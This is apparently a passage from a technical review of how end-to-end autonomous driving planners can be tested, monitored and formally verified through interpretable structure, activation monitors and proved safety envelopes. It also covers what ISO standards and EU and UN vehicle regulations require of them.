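Some planners produce a map of their surroundings as they plan a path. InterFuser predicts where nearby objects are and uses this map to set its speed. ReasonNet also predicts how the objects will move, and LAV draws the road layout and boxes around other road users. A tester can compare each map with the real scene. If a cyclist is missing from InterFuser's map, that could explain why the car did not slow down. However, a planner may not depend on a map that is only an additional output, and Gagvani and colleagues object that such outputs give little insight into how a network works inside.

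Mirzaie and Rosenhahn (2025), in *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, tried a milder form of structure. They started from TCP, a planner that uses one camera, and added a training term that rewards its internal feature maps for responding to different parts of the image. The term takes the highest value across all maps at each image cell and adds up these values. If two maps with two cells each have the values (0.9, 0.1), the total is 1.0. If the second map changes to (0.1, 0.9), the total rises to 1.8, so training favours maps that don't overlap.

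They tested the planner in closed loop in CARLA, a driving simulator whose public leaderboard uses 100 secret routes. The driving score combines the share of the route completed with a factor that falls with each violation.

| Planner | Sensors | Driving score | Route completed | Violation factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonNet, readable maps | 5 cameras, lidar | 79.95 | 89.9% | 0.89 |
| InterFuser, readable maps | 4 cameras, lidar | 76.18 | 88.2% | 0.84 |
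| TCP, combination of two models | 1 camera | 75.14 | 85.6% | 0.87 |
| TCP with localised features | 1 camera | 70.74 | 95.6% | 0.75 |
| LAV, readable maps | 4 cameras, lidar | 61.85 | 94.5% | 0.64 |
| TCP, reproduced | 1 camera | 58.56 | 83.1% | 0.69 |

In the fairest comparison, between the two single TCP models, the new term added 12 points. On a second set of routes, it raised the average score over five runs from 53.10 to 61.87, although the car also ran more stop signs.

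The gain in driving is clearer than the gain in readability. In one simulated town, the highlighted area covered 30% of the relevant objects, up from 9%, but only about 2% of the highlighted area lay on such objects in either version. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn also correlated the strength of the highlighting with the steering. For one control signal, the correlation changed from −0.22 to 0.12, which they count as an improvement, although the new correlation is weaker and so explains less of the steering. Because the features still have no names, a tester cannot identify which one to overwrite or which path to forbid.

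### Controllers small enough to read

In 2020, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues trained a lane-keeping controller with 19 control neurons and 253 connections, a type of network they called a neural circuit policy. A tester can plot the activity of every control neuron along a drive and see when each one affects the steering. However, a convolutional network first reduces the camera image to 32 numbers, and it is as hard to interpret as PilotNet. If the convolutional network misses a parked car, the 19 neurons can't correct the mistake. Lane keeping also requires no decisions about traffic lights or right of way.

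Paleja and colleagues trained decision trees for simulated driving. Each branch checks an input against a threshold, for example whether the gap is below 15 metres, and each endpoint contains a short formula for the controls. These trees come closest to ordinary code, so a tester could measure branch coverage and MC/DC, and use each untested branch to work out which scene to add. But the trees take speeds and positions as numbers, so another system has to extract them from the camera images.

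Neither approach seems to have scaled to city driving from camera images. Paleja has since co-written the study by Gagvani and colleagues, an attempt to explain a planner only after training it. Bellone, Sell and Soe suggest in *Glass-Box Automated Driving* that decision trees and rule-based systems may struggle with the nuanced decisions that busy traffic requires, but could work in restricted settings such as autonomous shuttles. A tree could also serve as the last part of a concept bottleneck, which would make the final step readable but would not remove any leakage in the concepts.

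### Monitors that watch the activations

A monitor checks a planner's activations for signs of trouble and can then alert a driver or a backup system, even if the planner isn't readable. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) describes a monitor that detects unfamiliar patterns.

1. Record the activations of one layer on the training scenes and put all the values on the same scale.
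2. Use principal component analysis to compress each list of activations to 128 numbers.
3. Fit a Gaussian mixture, which describes the training data as a few dozen overlapping clusters.
4. For a new scene, calculate how probable its activations are under this mixture. The negative logarithm of the result is the novelty score.
5. Raise an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold chosen on separate scenes.

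Suppose each scene's activations are compressed to a single number. City scenes cluster around 0 and motorway scenes around 10, each with a standard deviation of 1. A scene at 0.5 has a novelty score of 1.7, while one at 5 scores 13.4. The second scene lies at the overall average, so a monitor that measured only the distance from that average would miss it.

Advani and colleagues tested the method on LaneSegNet, a network that draws the lanes around the car, and counted a frame as a failure if the lanes were off by more than half a metre on average. The novelty monitor achieved an AUROC of 0.73, meaning that a randomly chosen failure had a 73% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen success. The 16% of frames it flagged had an average lane error of 0.66 m, compared with 0.47 m for the rest. Unfamiliarity is therefore only a rough guide to failure, and a planner that had learned to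 rely on the car ahead instead of the red light would fail in ordinary scenes.

Monitors trained on examples of failure did better, with an AUROC of 0.78 for LaneSegNet, but a monitor that used only the network's output reached 0.83. For VAD, an end-to-end planner, a monitor that read the planner's activations reached 0.87, while one that used the car's own state, the driving command and the planned path reached 0.92. Adding the activations to the second monitor did not clearly improve it.

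That comparison is partly circular because Advani and colleagues defined failure by the error of the planned path. They therefore repeated it with other kinds of failure, such as coming too close to another road user or touching the road edge, and the activations still added no clear benefit. A black-box monitor may be just as good in these cases.

Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *SRP*, report more favourable results in closed-loop simulation. Their monitor applies separate linear probes to the activations for other road users, the car itself and the map. It then combines the probes' scores ℓ over all N elements of the scene:

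risk = log((1/N) Σ exp(ℓ))

One dangerous vehicle therefore keeps the combined score high even among many harmless ones. For example, scores of 4, 0 and 0 combine to 2.9, whereas their average is 1.3. The monitor was trained to recognise the two seconds before a collision, a red-light or stop-sign violation, or a departure from the route.

The table compares it with a simpler monitor that measures how much the car's recent plans and controls have changed. Both raise false alarms in at most 5% of ordinary frames. A missed failure counts as a warning time of zero in the average.

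| Driving model | Failures caught, activations | Failures caught, plan changes | Warning time, activations | Warning time, plan changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | 50% | 51% | 0.70 s | 0.63 s |
| UniAD | 73% | 57% | 1.12 s | 0.77 s |
| VAD | 71% | 72% | 1.23 s | 1.16 s |

Liang and colleagues set these thresholds on the test routes, which a developer could not do in practice. When they fixed the thresholds beforehand, the activation monitor still performed better for UniAD and VAD. For DriveTransformer, it detected only 44% of failures, while the simpler monitor detected 60% and raised fewer false alarms.

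The monitor caught DriveTransformer's failures mostly by using the activations for the car itself. A version that used only those activations caught as many failures as the full monitor. This fits Advani and colleagues' finding that the car's state and planned path already contain most of the information that warns of a failure.

None of these monitors is ready to take over the car. False alarms in 5% of frames amount to three minutes in every hour of normal driving. For the failures it caught in DriveTransformer, the monitor gave about 1.4 seconds' warning on average, which is very little time for a distracted driver to take over. An automatic brake could slow a car from 50 km/h to about 9 km/h in that time, but it would also brake hard at every false alarm. Liang and colleagues did not let the monitor intervene in their tests.

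### Whether readable structure costs performance

Some argue that readable structure limits what a network can learn. Espinosa Zarlenga notes that label-free concept models still tend to trail ordinary networks in their own published evaluations. Gagvani and colleagues' planner has no labelled intermediate outputs such as maps. Human raters scored it higher than its rivals (7.77 against 7.69 for GTRS), but the margin is small and the planners differ in many other ways.

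Restricting a planner doesn't necessarily make it drive worse. Two planners with readable maps came first on the CARLA leaderboard, though they also had more cameras and lidar. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn's result is better evidence because they changed only the training. Holtz and colleagues' planner also drove better when its image information was compressed, although a compressed list of numbers is no easier for a tester to read.

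If a planner drives just as well after its developers add a bottleneck, the concepts may be sufficient for driving, or the bottleneck may leak so much other information that it restricts almost nothing. Researchers would need to report both driving scores and a leakage test to distinguish these explanations, and none of the driving studies described here reports both.

Companies differ in how they present their designs. Researchers at Motional and MIT maintain that CW-Net provides explanations without sacrificing performance. They also expect other companies' more advanced models to separate concepts better than their own experimental planner did, but this has not yet been shown. Wayve presents its system as end-to-end, while NVIDIA keeps a classical stack alongside its model.

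The options may differ less than these labels suggest. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that end-to-end systems also have structure, which they learn or optimise for planning. Bellone and colleagues favour a hybrid in which neural networks detect objects and readable rules govern decisions such as lane changes. This seems sensible for a tester, but it has the drawback that Holtz and colleagues attribute to modular systems, since a rule can use only what the detector passes on.

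As Tao and colleagues note, building readability into a network requires retraining it, so this approach can't help a tester who receives a finished network. CW-Net limits the retraining to the last layers, but Kenny and colleagues still needed the planner's original training data and concept labels for all of that data.

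## Formal proofs about driving networks and the role of features

Unlike test drives or an activation monitor, a formal proof can guarantee that a constraint on a driving network holds in scenes nobody has tried, because it covers infinitely many inputs at once. The hard part is stating precisely which inputs the proof should cover, and features might help do this for camera images.

### What a network verifier does

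A network verifier takes a trained network, a set of inputs and a requirement on the output. It tries either to prove that the output meets the requirement for every input in the set, or to find a counterexample, which is an input in the set whose output violates the requirement. If it runs out of time first, the requirement is neither proved nor disproved.

Suppose a network reads two pixels with brightness 0.6 and 0.3, and the tester lets each vary by up to 0.1. Then x₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.4. One ReLU neuron computes 3x₁ − 2x₂ − 0.5. The sum is smallest when x₁ is smallest and x₂ is largest, at 1.5 − 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.2. It is largest in the opposite case, at 2.1 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 1.2. If the planned speed is 10 minus four times the neuron's output, it lies between 5.2 and 9.2 m/s. This proves the speed stays below 9.5 m/s for every image in the set.

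If each pixel may vary by 0.2 instead, the sum ranges from −0.3 to 1.7, so the neuron's output can be 0 and the speed can reach 10 m/s. The image (0.4, 0.5) produces that speed, so it is a counterexample.

These interval bounds become too loose in larger networks because they ignore that neurons depend on the same pixels. Suppose a second neuron computes 3x₁ − 2x₂. In the first example, its output is always 0.5 higher than the first neuron's. The intervals, 0.7 to 1.7 and 0.2 to 1.2, show only that the difference lies between −0.5 and 1.5. Better tools bound each neuron by linear functions of the inputs, which preserves more of these dependencies. If the bounds are still too loose, the tools pick a neuron that could be either on or off and treat the two cases separately. Each split can double the work, the same doubling that makes MC/DC impractical for ReLU networks.

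### What size of network the tools can handle

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, compared 13 tools. The table shows some results for the winner, α,β-CROWN.

| Network | Requirement | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance, 300 neurons, 5 inputs | Rules for turn advisories | 139 | 47 | 0 |
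| VGG-16 image classifier, 138 million weights | Same answer after changes to one or more pixels | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Two vision transformers, about 70,000 weights each | Same answer after changes of up to 1/255 in every pixel | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Three traffic-sign classifiers, 0.9 to 1.8 million weights | Same answer after small changes in every pixel | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Reduced YOLO object detector, 52 × 52 pixels | Object still detected after small changes | 66 | 0 | 6 |

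The number of weights is evidently a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The transformers are tiny, but their attention layers involve more complicated functions than ReLU. The transformer benchmark also leaves out images that a simpler method could already verify, so 123 out of 200 understates the tool's ability. The traffic-sign result is more worrying for driving, because no tool proved a single case, even though two of the three classifiers recognise over 95% of German test signs.

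Developers can train networks to make such proofs easier, but the resulting networks are less accurate. The networks trained this way for the competition to withstand changes of 8/255 classified only 57% to 58% of ordinary test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove the answer stable for about 35%.

Proving properties of a complete driving planner still seems far out of reach. NVIDIA's compressed in-car model has about 2 billion parameters and isn't a plain image classifier. A scoring head on its own is much smaller and may be small enough to verify. Verification tools are improving quickly. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with an AI coding tool.

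Verifiers can be wrong too. The tool Act reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases, 77 more than the winner, but that benchmark contains hardly any counterexamples that could expose a false proof, and Act gave ten incorrect or unsupported answers elsewhere. Rounding also causes problems. Of 50 cruise-control cases, α,β-CROWN proved 34 and found counterexamples to the other 16. Two other tools found counterexamples to 17, so they must have refuted at least one property that α,β-CROWN proved. The competition penalised no tool for this, probably because its rules tolerate counterexamples that miss the limit by less than 0.0001. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like tools to output their proofs so that another program could check them.

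### No formula for a pedestrian

The table's requirements for camera images all concern small changes to a given picture. A tester would rather prove that the car slows down whenever a pedestrian is ahead. But nobody can define "a pedestrian is ahead" in terms of pixel values, because pedestrians differ in size, clothing, posture and lighting. Proving something about all possible images doesn't work either. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) points out that most combinations of pixel values are not meaningful images, and that nobody knows how to describe the realistic ones mathematically.

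Proofs about small changes can still be useful. *VeriX* (2022) applied verification to a network that estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway from a camera on its wing. With changes of up to 5%, the verified explanations mostly highlighted the centreline, as they should, and suggested that a modest change in brightness would not spoil the estimate. Other proofs cover much less. One competition benchmark lets an indoor camera move by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre, which a car at 50 km/h covers in less than a millionth of a second.

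Alternatively, a second network can define the images. In another competition benchmark, an image generator takes a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and draws a vehicle at that distance ahead. Another network then estimates the distance from the image. The verifier treats the two as one network with five inputs, so a tester can write "a vehicle between 10 and 11 metres ahead" as a range on the distance input. α,β-CROWN proved 8 of 21 such requirements and found counterexamples to 12. For an aircraft taxiing controller combined with a generator, it proved 59 of 60, though the requirement was only that the controller stays close to a simpler linear formula.

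These proofs assume that the generator can produce every relevant scene. Four numbers cannot describe every vehicle, road and kind of weather, so a real image may differ from anything the proofs cover.

Testers can also vary the scene itself, without attempting a formal proof. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) describes tests of Boeing's TaxiNet, another network that estimates position from a wing camera. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. The testers searched combinations of six scene parameters, including the starting position and direction, and simulated 30 seconds of taxiing for each. The requirement is easy to state with this method, but the result covers only the combinations they tried.

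### Rules over internal neurons

Gopinath, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues have worked on stating properties in terms of a network's activations instead of its input pixels. One of their methods, feature-guided analysis, starts with images labelled for a feature. *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025), a replication study, describes how the method records the neurons' activations for each image and trains a decision tree to predict the label from them. Each path through the tree becomes a rule. In an example from *Ensembles-based Feature Guided Analysis* (2026), a feature counts as present if the activation of neuron 31 in layer 1 is at most 4.32 and that of neuron 45 is at most 1.94.

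A tester could ask a verifier to prove that the planned speed stays below a limit whenever the activations satisfy the rule for "pedestrian ahead". The proof would only have to cover the part of the network after the neurons in the rule, so it would take less computation. But it would apply to a real pedestrian only if that pedestrian triggers the rule, and the evidence that pedestrians do so comes from a limited set of labelled images. If the earlier layers miss someone in dark clothing, the car may still hit them even though the proof is valid.

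*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) used a tool called Prophecy to extract related rules from TaxiNet. The tool used 5,554 images and the 160 neurons in the network's three dense layers to find rules that predict when an estimate will be off by more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. The study then used these rules as a monitor, rejecting any image that matched one. The monitor rejected 1,983 of 11,108 images (18%), which would interrupt a taxiing aircraft often. The rules are also statistical patterns that have not been proved.

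### Specifications in words

Labelling images for every feature is slow, so Mangal and colleagues take the concepts from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Their method has five steps.

1. The tester writes a specification, for example that whenever the network answers "truck", the concept "wheels" must be stronger than the concept "ears".
2. CLIP turns captions that mention each concept into a direction in its own activations.
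3. A linear map, fitted on training images, translates the tested network's activations into CLIP's.
4. The tester chooses a range for each of the network's 512 activations, from the lowest to the highest value seen in images that the network classified as trucks.
5. A solver searches these ranges for activations that the network would classify as a truck although "ears" is stronger than "wheels". If there are none, the specification holds throughout the ranges.

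The solver takes only a few seconds because the part of the network after these activations is a single linear layer. A driving planner's scoring heads may have several layers, which would require a more powerful solver. Mangal and colleagues tested the method on photographs of ten kinds of object, including cars and trucks, not on TaxiNet or a driving controller.

They acknowledge that the proof rests mainly on the assumption that the translation into concepts is accurate. The linear map reproduced 79% of the variance in CLIP's activations. In one case, CLIP classified a photograph of a plane correctly, but the tested network classified it as a ship, and so did CLIP when given the network's translated activations. To check the concepts, they measured how often expected relations held in labelled images, and tried to prove only those that held in more than 95% of the training images.

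Suppose two activations respond to a red light (r) and a green light (g), and the planner drives on only if g is at least r. The concept scores are r for "red light" and g + 0.1 for "green light". A solver can easily prove that the planner drives on only when "green light" has the higher score. But suppose a lorry partly hides a red light, so that r is 0.1, and a reflection raises g to 0.2. The planner then drives through the red light without violating the proved specification.

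Such a proof would be useful because it rules out one kind of fault, where the network detects a red light but drives on anyway. It can't replace evidence that the network detects red lights, and feature labels in driving models are not yet reliable enough to assume that it does.

An unusual scene may produce activations outside the ranges in step four, so the proof would not apply to it. The ranges also include combinations of activations that no real image produces, and a counterexample there may be meaningless.

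### Shorter proofs from a known mechanism

Understanding a network can also reduce the computation needed to prove something about it. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs are few enough that a computer can prove a model's accuracy by running the model on all of them.

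They then worked out how the models find the largest number. A model gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, so the largest gets most of the attention and the model copies it to the output. The order of the numbers hardly matters. A proof that uses these facts can check parts of the model separately and has far fewer combinations to check.

| Proof | Calculations | Accuracy proved |
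|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷, about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check the model's parts separately | 2²⁵, about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the mechanism | 2²¹, about 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first and loses less than five percentage points. The third is even shorter but proves much less, because the explanation doesn't fully match what the model does.

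Unlike a proof based on named features, this one doesn't assume that the explanation is right. The proof assumes the worst possible values for everything the explanation leaves out, so a poor explanation weakens the bound without making it false. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents the approach as a way to judge explanations, since better ones allow shorter proofs and tighter bounds.

The worst-case assumption is also the main obstacle to extending these proofs to larger models. Suppose ten parts of a network each contain an unexplained error of up to 0.1. If the errors are random, they usually add up to about 0.3 or less, but the proof has to allow for 1.0. Gross and colleagues found that such errors can quickly make a bound worthless, even in their one-layer models.

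Driving would be harder for two more reasons. First, nobody has an exact definition of good driving for every camera image, as there is for "the largest of four numbers". Second, the theorem concerns average accuracy, so a proof of 95% accuracy would not show which 5% of cases the model gets wrong. Those could include every case in which a child runs into the road.

### Circuits with guarantees

Most methods for finding circuits offer no proof that the circuit behaves like the full network on untested inputs, and even a small change to an input can make the two behave differently. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses techniques from network verification to find circuits with guarantees that hold over continuous ranges of inputs.

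A formal proof would be a natural next step for Motzkus and Bernhard's GTRS circuit, which may be short enough for current verifiers. It could establish that the traffic-light score depends on the listed features, to within a set error, for all activations in some range. If feature 58 were not on the list, the worry about the car ahead would largely disappear for that range. The proof would hold whatever the features were named, but it couldn't show that feature 58 stands for a car ahead.

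### A proved envelope around an untrusted network

Engineers can constrain a network without understanding it. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) described two cars on a single motorway lane in a logic for programs that control physical systems, and used the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove which accelerations keep the cars from colliding. The result is an envelope, a set of permitted actions for each situation, and any controller that stays inside it is safe.

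For a car driving behind another, the basic condition is that both could brake to a stop without touching:

x₁ + v₁²/(2b) + L < x₂ + v₂²/(2B)

Here x₁ and v₁ are the position and speed of the controlled car, x₂ and v₂ are those of the car in front, and L is the length of a car. The controlled car can always brake at a rate of at least b, and the car in front brakes at a rate of at most B. Any action other than braking needs extra distance, because up to T seconds may pass before the controller acts again.

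Suppose the controlled car travels at 30 m/s with b = 5 m/s², the car in front travels at 20 m/s with B = 8 m/s², L is 5 metres and T is 1 second. Their stopping distances are 90 and 25 metres, so braking is safe if the positions are more than 90 − 25 + 5 = 70 metres apart. Keeping the same speed for a second requires more than 100 metres, and accelerating at 5 m/s² for a second requires more than 135. At a distance of 110 metres, the envelope therefore allows braking or keeping the same speed, but not accelerating at 5 m/s².

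The guarantee has no time limit and holds for any reaction time up to T, for varying brake force, and for anything the other car does within its physical limits. Prebet and colleagues used it while a network was driving, both in a monitor, which replaces a forbidden action with braking, and in a shield, which picks the permitted action that the network rates highest. They ran 1,000 simulations of each combination. The table gives the crash rate, with the average reward (the simulator's measure of good driving) in brackets.

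| Car in front | Network alone | With monitor | With shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives normally | 0% (17.6) | 0% (16.7) | 0% (17.6) |
| Brakes hard | 99.6% (5.4) | 0% (16.5) | 0% (16.5) |

The network had rarely encountered hard braking in training, so it had not learned to keep a safe distance. Ordinary tests in the same simulator would have missed this. The shield prevented the crashes without making normal driving worse.

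They also tried to prove that the network stays inside the envelope by itself. The verifier took 3.6 hours and returned 14,917 regions of counterexamples. They then trained a smaller network, with two layers of 16 neurons, and exposed it to more emergency braking. It had no crashes in 1,000 simulations with a braking car in front, but the verifier still found 11,059 regions of counterexamples. Simulations started from these regions produced 8,713 crashes with a braking car and 4,852 with normal traffic. This is strong evidence for the value of proofs over random testing, and the proofs did not require interpreting any neurons.

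The proof was possible because the network's inputs are the positions and speeds of the cars, so "another car is 80 metres ahead" is an ordinary condition on the inputs. The proof assumes that these numbers are correct. In the example, the envelope requires a distance of 100 metres for the car to keep its speed. If a camera system reports 110 metres when the true distance is 80, the envelope wrongly permits the car to keep its speed. Engineers could allow for a known maximum error by adding it to the required distance, but this doesn't help when the camera system misses a car entirely.

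The proof also assumes that the controls match their names. In the simulator's original settings, "brake" only lowered the car's target speed by 5 m/s. A car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would therefore speed up to 15 m/s when told to brake. Prebet and colleagues had to change the settings and train a new network before their proof applied.

An envelope is probably better for keeping a safe distance, since radar or lidar can measure distances independently of the camera network. An envelope for red lights would be just as easy to write, with the stop line in place of the car ahead. But radar can't detect the colour of the light, so the guarantee would normally depend on a camera network recognising it.

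## What vehicle approval and safety standards ask for

No vehicle law or standard described below clearly requires a manufacturer to explain how its driving network works internally. Most leave the choice of evidence largely to the manufacturer, so such an explanation would probably be acceptable. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 document on AI in road vehicles, comes closest to requiring one.

A car must meet approval rules to go on sale in the EU. Standards from bodies such as ISO are voluntary, but manufacturers write them into supplier contracts, and courts may treat them as a measure of good practice.

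### Code and traceability in ISO 26262

ISO 26262 deals with hazards from malfunctions, such as a programming error or a failed chip. Developers assign each hazard an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, based on how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver could avoid the harm. The ASIL determines how strongly the 2018 edition recommends each measure of structural coverage for a unit of software.

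| Measure | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Recommended | Recommended |
| Branch coverage | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| MC/DC | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended |

If coverage is too low, the developer has to add tests or justify the gap. The standard also requires the developer to trace each safety requirement to the design and the tests.

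This is white-box testing in the ordinary sense, and it assumes that somebody wrote the code to meet the requirement. Pei and colleagues showed that code coverage is useless for a trained network, and a requirement can be traced only as far as a file of weights. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), addresses the problem in two annexes, one on the gaps in ISO 26262 for machine learning and the other on how to identify software units inside a neural network. Both annexes are informative, meaning they contain advice but no requirements.

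### Hazards without a malfunction

A network can run exactly as its developers trained it and still cause a crash. ISO 21448 (2022) covers such hazards, which arise when some circumstance (a triggering condition) exposes a weakness in what the system can do (a functional insufficiency). Developers have to look for both, and to reduce the number of hazardous scenarios they don't yet know about.

If the lead-vehicle correlation in GTRS means that the planner uses a car ahead as a cue for the traffic light, that is a functional insufficiency under ISO 21448, and a red light on an empty road is its triggering condition. Feature analysis could help developers find such insufficiencies and their triggering conditions sooner, but a developer who found this one on a test track would satisfy the standard just as well.

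### What ISO/PAS 8800 requires of a trained model

ISO/PAS 8800 extends both standards to AI. It concentrates on principles for building a safety argument for each project because, according to its introduction, uses of AI vary too much and the technology changes too fast for detailed requirements. *What's Really Different with AI* (2025) points out that the document presupposes a finished safety analysis of the whole vehicle system.

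ISO/PAS 8800 does contain some firm requirements, and Hawkins (2025) sets out many of them for the British standards body BSI in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*. The most relevant one requires developers, as part of safety analysis, to analyse the AI system's outputs and, "where reasonably practicable", its architectural elements. An architectural element could be a whole network or a scoring head, so the clause does not clearly extend to features. Developers could also argue that analysing the inside of a planner is not yet reasonably practicable, and the weak match between features and braking in SMTS would support them. That argument will get harder to make if the methods improve.

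Verification must also provide evidence for "confidence in the absence of unintended functionality". Black-box testing can hardly show that something is absent, so this requirement is probably the strongest reason in the document to use interpretability. However, the methods listed for deriving test cases are requirements analysis, equivalence classes of input, boundary values, and guessing likely errors from experience, none of which involves the network's internals.

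Hawkins works through the example of a traffic-sign network, with one requirement being that it detect stop signs correctly in 95% of frames within 80 metres. A car at 50 km/h covers that distance in about 5.8 seconds, which is 58 frames at ten frames a second. The network could meet the requirement by missing every sign in about three frames, which would be harmless, or by missing one sign in twenty completely. Hawkins leaves the system's architect to decide how many detections each sign needs, so the 95% figure is only one part of the safety argument.

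The evidence in the example consists of checks on the training data, a detection score of at least 0.90, and tests on images with added haze, supported by a formal verification tool. None of it concerns what the activations represent. That is defensible for this component because it outputs a list of signs, which a tester can compare with the signs on the road. An end-to-end planner outputs no such list, so its developer would have to define the stop-sign requirement in terms of the car's behaviour, or of a probe or feature inside the network that somebody had shown to be reliable.

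### Whether the standards demand causes

ISO/PAS 8800 describes how a triggering condition activates a fault or insufficiency, which produces an AI error that can spread through the system. Safety analysis has to identify these errors and their origins. Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, all at NVIDIA, conclude in *Output Type Before Quality* (2026) that many popular explanation methods cannot, even in principle, supply the evidence this analysis needs.

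One study scored six types of explanation against 19 criteria drawn from three ISO documents and AMLAS, a University of York guide to arguing that machine learning is safe. Each type got 2 points for every criterion its output could satisfy, 1 for a partial fit and 0 for none. On the criteria for identifying hazards, a structural causal model, which is a graph whose arrows show which variables affect which, scored 8 out of 8. The best non-causal method scored 3. SHAP ranks inputs by their contribution to the output but doesn't show how they affect one another. GradCAM heat maps failed 14 of the 19 criteria. On the criteria for monitoring a car in operation, the causal graph and the written reasons from a vision-language-action model both scored 4 out of 6.

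These scores depend on how Priyadershi and colleagues read the standards. They take "cause" to mean an effect that one could measure by intervening, and they acknowledge that other readings would not favour any method so clearly. They also did the scoring themselves, and they scored only the type of output, so a graph with all its arrows wrong would still get full marks.

That last problem appeared in their own trial. They disturbed 1,996 recorded drives in seven ways, including fog, blur and changes in brightness, and ran a vision-language-action model on them. At their main statistical threshold, the causal graph connected only three of the seven disturbances to changes in the planned path, although simply comparing disturbed with undisturbed runs showed an effect for all seven. When they tried to diagnose the cause of a failure from later signals, they were right 30.4% of the time, compared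 with 30.8% for always naming the most common cause. SHAP also had failures, such as ranking brightness eighth in a scene where a change in brightness coincided with a 32-metre shift in the path.

The analysis is a good argument against submitting heat maps as proof of why a car failed. It is weaker support for white-box testing, because a graph linking disturbances to paths can be built by changing inputs and recording outputs. Even on the strict reading, a standard can require causal evidence without requiring access to the network's internals. Sparse autoencoders were not among the six types, but switching off one of their features and rerunning the planner measures the effect of an intervention. By the same logic, that should count as causal evidence if the feature's name is right.

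UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, is voluntary too. It requires an independently assessed safety case, whose topics include the training data, robustness to variation in the inputs, and changes to a learned component after release. UL 4600 sets no pass mark and prescribes no method for analysing a trained model, so a developer may use feature-level evidence or leave it out.

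### EU approval of driverless vehicles

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* is the main binding text in Europe. It covers driverless vehicles in a predefined area, on a fixed route between hubs, or in automated valet parking. This includes robotaxis operating in a predefined area, but not private cars that drive themselves anywhere.

The manufacturer must declare that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risk, defined as more risk than a manually driven vehicle would pose in comparable service. The manufacturer must also run a safety management system, test the vehicle in normal, critical and failure scenarios, assess the credibility of its simulations, and report data from vehicles in use.

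Two items in the required documents concern the software's internals. One is an outline of the software architecture, for which the regulation suggests a block diagram. For an end-to-end model, the most important block in that diagram may be labelled only "neural network". The other item is the "means by which the realization of ADS logic is determined", where ADS stands for automated driving system. For hand-written software, the manufacturer would naturally provide design documents. For a trained network, it could probably meet the requirement by describing the data and the training procedure, which would tell an assessor how the logic was produced without explaining the logic itself.

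The Commission amended the regulation on 3 March 2026. According to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026), the amendment took effect on 24 March and removed the limit on how many vehicles with automated valet parking a manufacturer can have approved. The recitals published by Europalov, a Norwegian service that follows EU law, justify additional requirements for these vehicles, including validation "through selected scenarios". The amendment therefore keeps the original approach of testing behaviour.

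In *A Laboratory on the Road*, Eriksson (2026) analyses the regulation as a response to opacity. He identifies three changes in how Europe regulates vehicles. Authorities limit where an automated vehicle may operate, they use scenarios to evaluate its overall behaviour rather than the mechanisms of its components, and they rely more on road tests and on surveillance after sale. In his view, the approval process never resolves the uncertainty about these systems and continues after the vehicles are on the road, with the public as subjects of an experiment.

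Eriksson's description of the scenario tests matches the regulation's text, although the two document requirements mean that an authority does see an outline of the mechanism. He also argues that opening the network would not be enough, because the behaviour that emerges when a vehicle interacts with an open environment is opaque too, a form of opacity he adds to the usual list. Even a perfect account of the planner would not let us predict how a cyclist reacts to a hesitant car. This is a good reason to keep the scenario tests, but it doesn't show that they are sufficient. GTRS might pass every red-light scenario in which another car is waiting and still fail when there is none.

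The EU's AI Act adds little for now, because its duties for high-risk AI do not apply directly to systems covered by vehicle approval law. The Commission must take those duties into account when it writes future vehicle rules. One duty is to make a system transparent enough for its users to interpret its output, which requires far less than describing its internal features.

### The UN regulation

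The UN's vehicle forum adopted worldwide rules for automated driving on 24 June 2026, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. There are two parallel texts because countries belong to different treaties. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 is for the parties to a separate treaty, including the United States and China, and each country has to turn it into national law.

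Regulation 185 will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of member countries object. In a notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave them six months to do so.

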